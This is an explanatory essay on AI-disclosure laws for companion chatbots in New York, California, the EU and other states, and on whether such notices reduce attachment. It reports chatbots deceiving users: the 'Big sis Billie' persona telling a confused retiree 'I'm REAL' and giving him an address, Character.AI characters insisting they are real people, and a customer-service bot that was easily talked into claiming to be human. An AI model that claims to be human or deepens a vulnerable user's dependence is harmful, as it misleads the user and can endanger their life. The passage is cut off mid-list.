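# Why disclosures that a chatbot is an AI may fail for emotionally attached users

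## What an AI disclosure is meant to change

Companion chatbots are programs that keep up a personal relationship with a user across many conversations, as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, a service where users design characters and talk to them. Laws in the United States and the European Union now require many such services to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Character.AI shows users a message that begins, "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person." In the rest of the message, Character.AI tells users to treat the chatbot's output as fiction and not to rely on it for facts or advice, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service.

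An AI disclosure is any message telling a user that the system they are talking to is an AI and not a person. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public and has the legal duty to disclose. Some disclosure laws aim only to prevent deception, such as a sales bot passing for an employee. With companion chatbots, the concern is also attachment and reliance. Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot, seen for example in distress at losing it. Reliance is what the user does because of that bond, such as spending hours with the chatbot, following its advice, or replacing friends or doctors with it. To address attachment and reliance, a disclosure would have to change what the user feels and does, and it is far from obvious that it can.

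### The forms a disclosure takes

The simplest AI disclosure is a notice at the start of a conversation. New York requires one, though no more than once a day, along with periodic reminders at least every three hours during use. Under the enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator need only state that the user "is not communicating with a human".

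A permanent label stays on the screen for the whole conversation, so it is there when the user is most absorbed. But because it never changes, users can easily stop noticing it.

Some timed messages are not AI disclosures. Character.AI has said it will remind all users after an hour of chatting, but TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* ties that reminder to worries about screen time. A reminder about time spent may not change what the user believes about the chatbot.

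A truthful answer when the user asks differs from other disclosures because the chatbot itself has to produce it. It is also well timed, since the user is already wondering. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) notes that Utah imposes roughly this duty on mental health chatbots. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action published an exchange that illustrates the reason for such a rule. A user presented as 15 years old told a chatbot modelled on the American football player Patrick Mahomes that his mother thought it was an AI. The chatbot mocked the mother and laughed off the idea.

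The last form of disclosure states that the system has no feelings. One New York bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required operators to announce in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section does not include that sentence. North Carolina's proposed SB624 goes further, as Frei and Sparzynski describe it. Users would learn that the companion is neither human nor sentient, that it is a statistical model built to mimic conversation, and that it does not experience emotions such as love or have preferences of its own. Many states restrict what the chatbot itself may claim. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve enacted companion chatbot laws and reports that most states require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to minors that they are human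 or sentient.

### From notice to harm

Whatever its form, a disclosure has a long way to travel before it does anybody any good. Six things have to happen:

1. The user notices the message. Attention to a message that people see repeatedly tends to decline, which psychologists call habituation.
2. The user understands it. "Not a real person", placed beside a character with a famous athlete's name, could mean that no human is typing, or merely that the athlete isn't.
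3. The user believes it. The character may be telling them the opposite. They may also weigh the evidence in favour of the conclusion they want, which is motivated reasoning.
4. The belief changes what the user feels. Someone can accept every word and be just as attached as before. If the two sit badly together, the discomfort (cognitive dissonance) may push them to explain the conflict away and keep the bond.
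5. The changed feeling changes what the user does. Caring a little less is compatible with logging on every night.
6. The changed behaviour reduces harm. A person who gives up the chatbot and has nobody else to talk to may be no better off.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and most studies measure only one or two of them. A survey in which nearly everyone remembers the notice is evidence only that people noticed it.

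A reminder may also make an attached user feel worse. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, raised this possibility in a 2026 commentary in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to research on people who draw comfort from a chatbot but feel sad that it is not human. A reminder brings up that sadness. Their gravest concern is that a message stressing that the companion does not exist in this reality could feed a wish to leave this reality and join it. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed such a wish. This one case cannot show that reminders cause such harm, and the effect of a reminder in it is not on record. According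 to Michigan State University (2026), the commentary mainly calls for research on how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence and which wording works best.

### ELIZA

Even with the earliest chatbots, users could know they were talking to a program and still not treat it like one. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his program ELIZA in a paper of January 1966, which *ELIZA* (Bilofsky, 1981) reprints with the manual for a home-computer version. The program is very simple. It scans the user's sentence for keywords, swaps the pronouns, matches the result against a list of patterns, and inserts the matching words into a ready-made reply. In Bilofsky's example, a user types "You are really helping me" and gets back "What makes you think I am really helping you?" When the program finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier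 remark.

Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking and offered little direction. He chose the role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker. A user likewise assumes that the program understands, defends that belief by crediting it with knowledge and insight, and gives the belief up only when the replies become too odd to explain away.

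Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper on ELIZA by claiming that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, it loses its magic, and the observer stops thinking of it as intelligent and sees it as a curiosity. This is about the strongest form of the case for disclosure, since he had in mind a full explanation of the program, not just a one-line label.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) describes what ought to have been an ideal test of whether knowing that a chatbot is a machine changes how people treat it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he writes. After a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

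The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is weak evidence because it is a single anecdote about a woman he never named. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, report that their research team discussed whether she might be fictional or a composite of several users, though a later update to their post says they are now fairly sure who she was. Weizenbaum also told people trying DOCTOR for the first time to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to drop the role, so his instructions created some of the intimacy. The secretary may also have asked for privacy simply because Weizenbaum was standing there reading, just as people close the door to write in a diary without believing that it understands them.

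Weizenbaum drew a stronger conclusion. In 1967 he took the episode as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, and in his 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The diary reading doesn't require any delusion. On both readings, though, knowing it was a machine did not stop her from having a personal conversation with it, which is what matters for disclosure. Later writers called the general tendency to read understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect.

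### Who learns anything from "this is not a human"

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum also reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Just before that, he had asked what a person who has been told that ELIZA is a machine comes to believe about it from talking to it. Together with the secretary's case, these remarks suggest dividing users into three groups, and a disclosure has a different purpose for each.

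Some users think they are talking to a person, and for them a disclosure is meant to replace a false belief. Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at Bolt Beranek and Newman, describes an early example in *A Turing Test Passed* (2024). In the 1960s, one of the firm's vice presidents came to the computer room on a Saturday morning, found a note asking people to type their messages into a teletype, and assumed that the line ran to Bobrow's home. In fact a version of DOCTOR was running on it. The vice president wanted to use the computer for a sales demonstration and got a string of questions in return. Then he left out the full stop that the program needed before it would answer. Furious at the silence, he phoned Bobrow, woke him up and demanded, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" Bobrow needed a while to convince him that he had been typing to a program. A disclosure at the top of the page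 would probably have corrected his mistake.

Others know that the chatbot is software and are attached anyway. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users at length. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, which the researchers call bounded personhood. The study recruited only heavy users, partly through social media groups devoted to the two chatbots, so it shows that this combination exists beyond anecdotes but not how common it is in the wider population. It also found that users were partly attracted by the chatbot's constant availability and unfailing patience, which no human could offer. A disclosure that the chatbot is not human may therefore remind these users of something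 they like about it.

Some users know that a chatbot is software and still believe that it is conscious or that it loves them. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and deserved to be treated as an employee. He must have known that it was a computer program. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that his own questions helped to confirm what he already believed. He began one question by assuming that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient.

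Explanations of why conversation has this power are partly speculative, but Reinecke and colleagues bring together some suggestive experiments. In one, infants of about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box then rotated to one side, the infants looked in that direction, as they do with people but normally don't with objects. Taking turns in a conversation was apparently enough, without a face or a body. In another, participants walked through an empty virtual forest looking for other beings. Those led to expect a 95 percent chance of an encounter thought they saw more beings than those led to expect 5 percent. The second result offers some hope for a notice at the start, since expectations evidently matter. But the notice needs to lower the expectation that there is a mind on the other end, and "not a human" doesn't address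 that. A user can fully accept that the chatbot isn't human and still believe it is a new kind of being.

Telling users that the system has no feelings at least addresses the right belief, but this claim is much easier to reject than the claim that no human is typing. The operator is in a position to know whether a human is typing, while philosophers disagree about whether a program could be conscious. A user who thinks the company is wrong about its own product, or is hiding something, will see the denial as a mistake or a lie.

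So only people in the vice president's position learn something new from "this is not a human". Supporters of reminders answer that a reminder doesn't need to tell users anything new. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know it's an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process". This is a sensible hypothesis, and unlike the usual argument from deception, it is about attached users who already know they are talking to an AI. It assumes that this knowledge has slipped out of mind and that bringing it back will weaken their attachment.

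Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support" the seemingly intuitive idea that users would get less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Campos-Castillo adds that reminders might even increase attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe that something non-human won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding leads to attachment. If she is right, reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could encourage them to confide more.

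Frei and Sparzynski point out that the duty to inform under the EU's AI Act does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonable person that the system is an AI. This exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it leaves out people who were never deceived and are attached anyway. New York's reminder requirement has no such exception.

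## New York's three-hour reminder and the laws that followed

New York's reminder is part of article 47 of the state's General Business Law, which lawmakers passed with the budget in May 2025 and took effect on 5 November 2025. New York was the first state to require safeguards of this kind for AI companions, according to *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. California followed two months later.

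AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law's full text. The law covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user. A system must remember earlier conversations or preferences and use them to personalise the chat, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings is probably outside the law.

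Article 47 also excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Under the last exclusion, the operator of a general assistant can argue that it owes its users no notice, even if some are deeply attached to it. Manoli and colleagues found such attachment among users of ChatGPT as well as Replika.

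Where the law applies, it protects anyone in the state, adult or child, who uses the companion for personal purposes. The notification can be spoken or written but must be "clear and conspicuous". The opening notice "need not exceed once per day", but reminders are due "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions".

Some summaries of the law still include the statement about human emotion, which the enacted text omits. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, describes the statement as mandatory. A March 2025 bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), contained the statement and would also have let people sue if a violation led to their injury. Under the enacted law, only the attorney general can bring a case, and penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention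 fund.

### Two hundred minutes a day

A user who talks to a companion for 40 minutes at a time, starting at 8:00, 11:30, 15:00, 18:30 and 22:00, spends 200 minutes in conversation, more than three hours. The number of notices the operator must give depends on what counts as one "interaction" and on what the three-hour timer measures, and Article 47 defines neither.

| Reading of article 47 | Notices owed | When they appear |
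|---|---|---|
| Each session is a separate interaction | 1 | 8:00, at the start of the first session |
| The day is one continuing interaction, and the timer counts minutes of use | 2 | 8:00, and again at 22:20, when use reaches 180 minutes |
| The day is one continuing interaction, and the timer runs by the clock | 5 | At the start of every session, because each begins three and a half hours after the last notice |

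One notice seems the most natural reading. The once-a-day cap excuses the operator from repeating the opening notice at the other four sessions, and no session comes close to three hours. Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor in the State Senate, seems to agree. Her office's summary, the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025), describes a notification at least once daily "and for ongoing chats lasting more than 3 hours". Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), uses the phrase "every three hours of continued companion use", which could support adding up minutes across sessions. Counting the time between sessions as well is the hardest reading to defend, since the daily cap would then have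 almost no effect for anyone who spreads their sessions out. But the question is open enough that Davis Polk warns operators about it. Conversations with a companion rarely have a clear end, because the user puts the phone down and later picks up the same thread.

If the law requires only one notice a day here, this user spends more than 23 hours a week with the companion and sees seven notices, each before the day's first conversation. Someone who spends the same 200 minutes in one sitting sees a second notice after three hours, with 20 minutes left. Most users will never see that second notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis of California's bill, cites a figure of around two hours a day for the average Character.AI user. The figure comes from a website that compiles statistics, so it may be off by a lot,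 but someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would stop an hour before the reminder.

Whether this matters depends on what the reminder is for, and New York's politicians gave different answers. Alex Bores, the Assembly member whose "interrupts that process" argument came up above, meant the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment", as he put it in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). Hochul's announcement lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Gonzalez said vulnerable users needed protection from relying on digital companionship over support from real people they can trust. A three-hour timer is well suited to Hochul's concern about time, but not to Bores's about attachment or Gonzalez's about chatbots replacing human support. On Bores's theory, the message has to arrive while the user is starting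 to treat the chatbot as a person, and article 47 probably never requires one at such a moment for the user with five sessions.

Signs of dependence could also trigger a reminder. In the draft of its 2026 rules on human-like AI services, China combined a reminder after two hours with a prompt for users who show such signs. This prompt could reach the person with five short sessions, whom a timer misses. But operators would need a workable definition of dependence, and they would have to monitor users' very private conversations and habits closely enough to recognise it.

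### California's reminder for everyone becomes a reminder for some

California's law, Senate Bill 243, began as a stricter version of New York's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyses Senator Steve Padilla's draft of 28 March 2025. The draft required operators to notify every user at the start of any interaction, with no daily cap, and at least every three hours after that. The user with five sessions would have seen five notices, assuming each session counts as an interaction. The draft also required operators to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, and to undergo regular third-party audits.

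Padilla focused on attachment and harm, calling companion chatbots "uniquely addictive" and citing a Florida teenager who had ended his life after forming an attachment to one. Trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, focused on deception. They argued that users of general-purpose models are much less likely to be confused about whether they are talking to a bot, so reminders would be unnecessary. They added that California already had a law against deceptive bots. That 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, and anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

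In July the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected this argument, writing, "The bill is not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human". They wrote that the concern was the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm. To show why the bill should cover general-purpose models, they cited a woman profiled in The New York Times who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, though she obviously knew what it was. At this stage the draft still required the reminder for all users.

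A floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), lists the changes made by the amendments of 4 September 2025. Operators would have to tell users that they were talking to a bot only where users would otherwise be misled. The three-hour reminder would apply only to users whom the operator knows to be minors. Self-reporting replaced the outside audits, and smart speakers and some video game characters became exempt. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. In its letter, the group complained that the amendments sharply cut back notifications and would give parents and users "a false sense of protection". It also objected that operators can easily ignore a duty that depends on their actually knowing a user's age.

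Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice to adults only if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into believing they were interacting with a human. It does not specify when or how often the notice must appear. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are interacting with AI and must "by default" remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The words "by default" seem to allow a setting that turns the reminder off.

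The California legislature made deception the condition for notifying adults, even though the bill's defenders had said that deception was not the point. As a result, an adult in California who spends 200 minutes a day on an openly artificial companion service is owed no notices.

### Why an obvious AI can be the one people are most attached to

The reasonable-person condition, which considers only whether users might be fooled, suits a customer service line, where the main danger is that somebody mistakes a bot for an employee. It suits companion chatbots less well. The July analysis quotes a description of Replika in which users choose a relationship type, pay extra for statuses such as partner or spouse, and can write a backstory for their companion. Someone who has taken these steps knows the companion isn't human but is already becoming attached to it, and personalising it quite possibly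 strengthens the bond. The condition will therefore tend to exempt dedicated companion services, where one would expect to find many of the most attached users.

The test also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and the people lawmakers worry about are often not in an ordinary state of mind. The same analysis recounts the case of a Belgian father of two who turned to a chatbot called Eliza (no relation to Weizenbaum's program) for refuge from his anxiety about the climate and, by its account, eventually believed that she was a real person. He later took his own life. California's test would not have entitled him to a notice if a reasonable person would not have made the same mistake.

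However, characters sometimes insist that they are human, as the Patrick Mahomes chatbot did when the user's mother had doubts, and a service full of such characters cannot be confident that no reasonable person would believe them. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), also a law firm's guide, notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Because users can sue, it suggests that companies may want to disclose even if they believe many consumers will realise they aren't talking to a human. Many adults in California will probably see a label for this reason, but an operator that shows one out of caution chooses the wording and timing, and may be free to drop it.

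The European Union's rule has the same gap. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed some of its duties, but not the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. It did postpone the duty to mark generated content in machine-readable form, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the new deadline for systems already on the market.

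The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They describe the purpose of Article 50 as reducing the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. Of these, only manipulation is close to people's concerns about companion chatbots. Article 50 requires disclosure "at the latest at the time of the first interaction" and sets no interval for repeating it. A provider can therefore comply fully with a single message on the first day of a relationship that lasts for years, or with no message if it is obvious enough that the user is talking to an AI.

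Exempting cases where a chatbot is obviously an AI excludes the users New York's reminder is meant for, who know they are talking to an AI but have stopped thinking about it. The EU and California laws aim to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a human. Only New York's also aims to address attachment, so it is more open to criticism if reminders turn out not to weaken attachment, or to hurt people who already know the chatbot is an AI and grieve.

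### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare these laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most apply to chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over time, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which is broad enough to include general assistants. Some states require a disclosure at the start, while others require repeated or persistent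 notices in long conversations, often with stricter rules for minors.

Washington's law goes furthest on honesty, requiring providers to prevent chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user. Several other states have this rule for minors only. The rule solves a problem that a notice can't, because a label at the top of the screen does little if the character denies it. Its weakness is that it covers only express claims. A companion that talks about its childhood, complains of a headache or writes "I miss you" has not expressly claimed to be human, and neither has one that claims to be a conscious machine. The rule probably changes very little for users who accept that their companion is software and believe that it loves them.

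Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection; at that point, New York's and Rhode Island's did not. These laws typically require operators to block sexual content, avoid features, such as points, that push children to keep chatting, and prevent the chatbot from discouraging children from seeking help from adults. In most states these duties begin when the operator knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, which at least partly answers the complaint that operators can avoid finding out. Connecticut prohibits anyone from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

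Colorado also bars chatbots from passing as licensed professionals, including lawyers and dietitians as well as therapists. Its attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces its law. Rules like these can matter as much as the statute. New York's article 47 does not provide for them, though a short rule could settle when one interaction ends.

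### New York turns to what the chatbot does

On 28 October 2026 Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), adds an article 48 that bars operators from providing twelve "unsafe" features to minors, and it has little to do with notices. The features include outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions, outputs implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, flattery, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret.

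Operators also may not let the chatbot ask a minor unprompted emotional questions, or use personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. The attorney general can prohibit other features that simulate companionship. Under article 47, an AI companion is defined by memory, unprompted emotional questions and a simulated relationship. New York has therefore more or less prohibited AI companions for children, while still allowing chatbots without those features.

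The new law also covers more systems than article 47. It applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, which includes general assistants unless they can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. An operator may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, ticking a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough, though the operator may accept a user's statement that they are under 18. Adults who refuse an age check will therefore lose these features too. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

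The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Bores, its sponsor there, referred to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames his suicide on ChatGPT. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that without such a law, legislators could no longer face parents and claim to take their children's safety seriously. In May 2025 he had argued for the reminder, and he may well still believe in it. S9051B leaves article 47 unchanged, so the reminders continue, but legislators no longer rely on them to protect minors. Adults who pass the age check can have a companion with all of the listed features. Apart from the referral to a crisis line, their main protection is still a sentence stating that the companion is not human.

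Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law shows states moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are built and behave. In the same report, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she also raised the main objection, that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that praises a child's good essay might be flattering the child or giving an accurate assessment.

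### The case for a notice anyway

One argument for requiring disclosure is that a missing notice is easier to prove than something as vague as sycophancy. The operator either showed the message or didn't, and its own logs will usually settle the matter. New York's attorney general doesn't need to prove that anybody was harmed, can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens, and can seek a penalty for each day of a violation.

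TechNet objected to letting users sue under SB 243 because operators would face liability for trivial violations, such as a glitch that makes a notice miss its three-hour interval. This suggests that the duty can be enforced, since companies don't usually worry about glitches in duties that nobody can enforce. But a duty this mechanical is also easy to satisfy without changing anything else about the product. An operator can show every reminder on time while the character keeps telling the user it loves them.

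Disclosure also prevents deception, which is a real problem even if most attached users don't have it. The July analysis describes a Bland AI customer service bot that WIRED had tested in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, but it was easy to talk it into claiming to be human. People who, like the vice president at the teletype, don't know they are talking to a machine deserve to find out. A law that helps only them is still worth having, and complying with it costs operators next to nothing.

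States can already sue over deception. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults. But in such a case the state has to prove that the company misled people, which can take years and is open to argument at every step. A notice law is simpler to enforce because the state only has to show what was on the screen.

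California lets users recover at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they suffered "injury in fact as a result of a violation". A user who knew that the companion was an AI would have a hard time showing that a missing notice caused the injury. The defendant's best argument would be that a reminder wouldn't have made any difference, so the right to sue is less useful if the evidence that reminders work is weak.

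A similar problem could arise under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that courts are much more lenient about compelled commercial speech than about content-based restrictions, which face strict scrutiny. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the draft's limits on encouraging engagement on First Amendment grounds, and the enacted law doesn't contain them. The group also objected to the warning that companions may be unsuitable for some minors, so disclosures can be challenged too. Still, a short factual notice is probably the easiest of these measures to defend in court, so it is reasonable for legislators to start with it.

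But even under the lenient standard, the measure must directly advance a substantial government interest. Telling people the truth at the start of a conversation clearly helps prevent deception. Bores, however, justified repeating the message every three hours as a way to prevent attachment. To defend the repetition on that ground, a state may have to show that it reduces attachment, which is so far a hypothesis.

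## When the label says AI and the character says it is real

A disclosure law changes something only if operators weren't already showing the notice. Operators were already showing it in two of the best-documented cases of harm, those of a 76-year-old man in New Jersey and the Florida teenager whom Senator Padilla cited in support of California's bill.

### Big sis Billie

In 2023 Meta launched a chatbot called Billie, an older-sister character who gave advice and had the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta dropped that version within a year but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger, with a picture of a different woman. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook, set out to visit the character in New York. Hurrying to the train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*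 (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, is based on the family's account and the chat transcript.

Meta's interface identified Billie as an AI in two places. Text at the top of the chat read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in smaller type beneath her name. But next to her picture, Meta also put a blue check mark, which it uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Someone who knew the mark from other accounts could reasonably have taken it to mean that Billie was a real person.

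Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. Billie flirted from the start. He addressed her as a sister, and when she said her feelings went beyond sisterly love, he suggested that they meet before going any further. She offered to come to him, but he offered to visit her instead and then repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" she replied. When he asked where she lived, she gave him a New York address and a door code.

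His condition made it hard for him to judge any of this. A stroke in 2017 had ended his working life, and by early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away. He told Billie, in garbled messages, about the stroke and his confusion.

His family tried to keep him at home. Linda told him that he no longer knew anyone in the city, put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand to the hardware store, got the neighbours to chat with him and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who told Linda they couldn't stop his father from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. None of the family knew about Billie, and Linda suspected that somebody meant to rob him, so the warnings he heard were about robbery.

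When they opened Messenger the next day, Julie immediately told Linda, "Mom, it's an AI." She recognized it from the same signs that had left her father unsure, but she was in good health, had no bond with Billie and was looking for an explanation. She believes that if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him. That is plausible, since he asked more than once whether Billie was real. But he also left despite the pleas of his wife and daughter, and nobody can know whether he would have taken in a truthful answer.

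Meta's rules did not restrict its chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet, according to an internal document of more than 200 pages that Horwitz obtained. A companion story, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, adds that the rules let Meta's AI produce some false content as long as it stated that the content was untrue, such as a claim that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection. Meta therefore already treated a disclaimer as a remedy for falsehood, and Wongbandue's chat did begin with a warning that messages might be inaccurate.

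Meta declined to comment on his death or on why it lets chatbots claim to be real. Four months after he died, its personas were still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter in test chats and saying they were real people.

Like the vice president at the teletype, Wongbandue seems to have believed he was talking to a person, although he had doubts. A disclosure is most likely to help this kind of user, but it didn't help him.

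### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Most of the public detail comes from her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), which contains allegations, not findings.

According to the complaint, Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He withdrew to his room, quit the school basketball team, and spent his snack money on a subscription. His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times without learning about the app. After his parents confiscated his phone, he tried to reach the character on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. The complaint also alleges that when he told the character about suicidal thoughts, it stayed in role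 and kept returning to the subject.

Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in October 2024 that a disclaimer above every chat told users that "everything Characters say is made up!" But the complaint alleges that many characters, when asked, "insist that they are real people" and deny being chatbots. It describes a messaging screen built to look like a chat between humans, with three dots that suggest someone is typing, and characters that write "Uhm" and "Heh" as if hesitating. It proposes, among other changes, that characters identify themselves as AI when asked and that disclaimers be more prominent.

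Accounts differ on whether Sewell believed Daenerys was real. The complaint alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that she was not, but Roose reported that he knew no human was typing back. Garcia's lawyers had a reason to stress the first account. Under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, the deception must have harmed the person it misled, so their case would have been weaker if Sewell knew he was talking to software.

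His journal suggests that the truth may lie between the two accounts. He wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character and that when they were apart, both of them "get really depressed and go crazy". Somebody who writes this at least half believes that the character has feelings, and he can believe that while knowing that no human is typing. Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups representing his parents, says that the chatbot repeatedly steered him back to talk of "shifting" dimensions, which apparently means moving into another reality. If he had come to think that Daenerys existed somewhere else, a label stating that no human was typing would not have contradicted that belief. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about how reminders affect users who think this way.

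### What the court decided

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go forward after the defendants asked it to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the order doesn't establish what happened to Sewell.

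Four of its rulings bear on disclosure:

- The deception claim survived. The court accepted that characters insisting they are real, or posing as licensed therapists, could count as deceptive conduct, and that Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real. It noted that she had never specifically alleged that he thought the therapist characters were licensed.
- The app counts as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. A plaintiff can therefore argue that human mannerisms are a defect, in the way that a faulty brake is.
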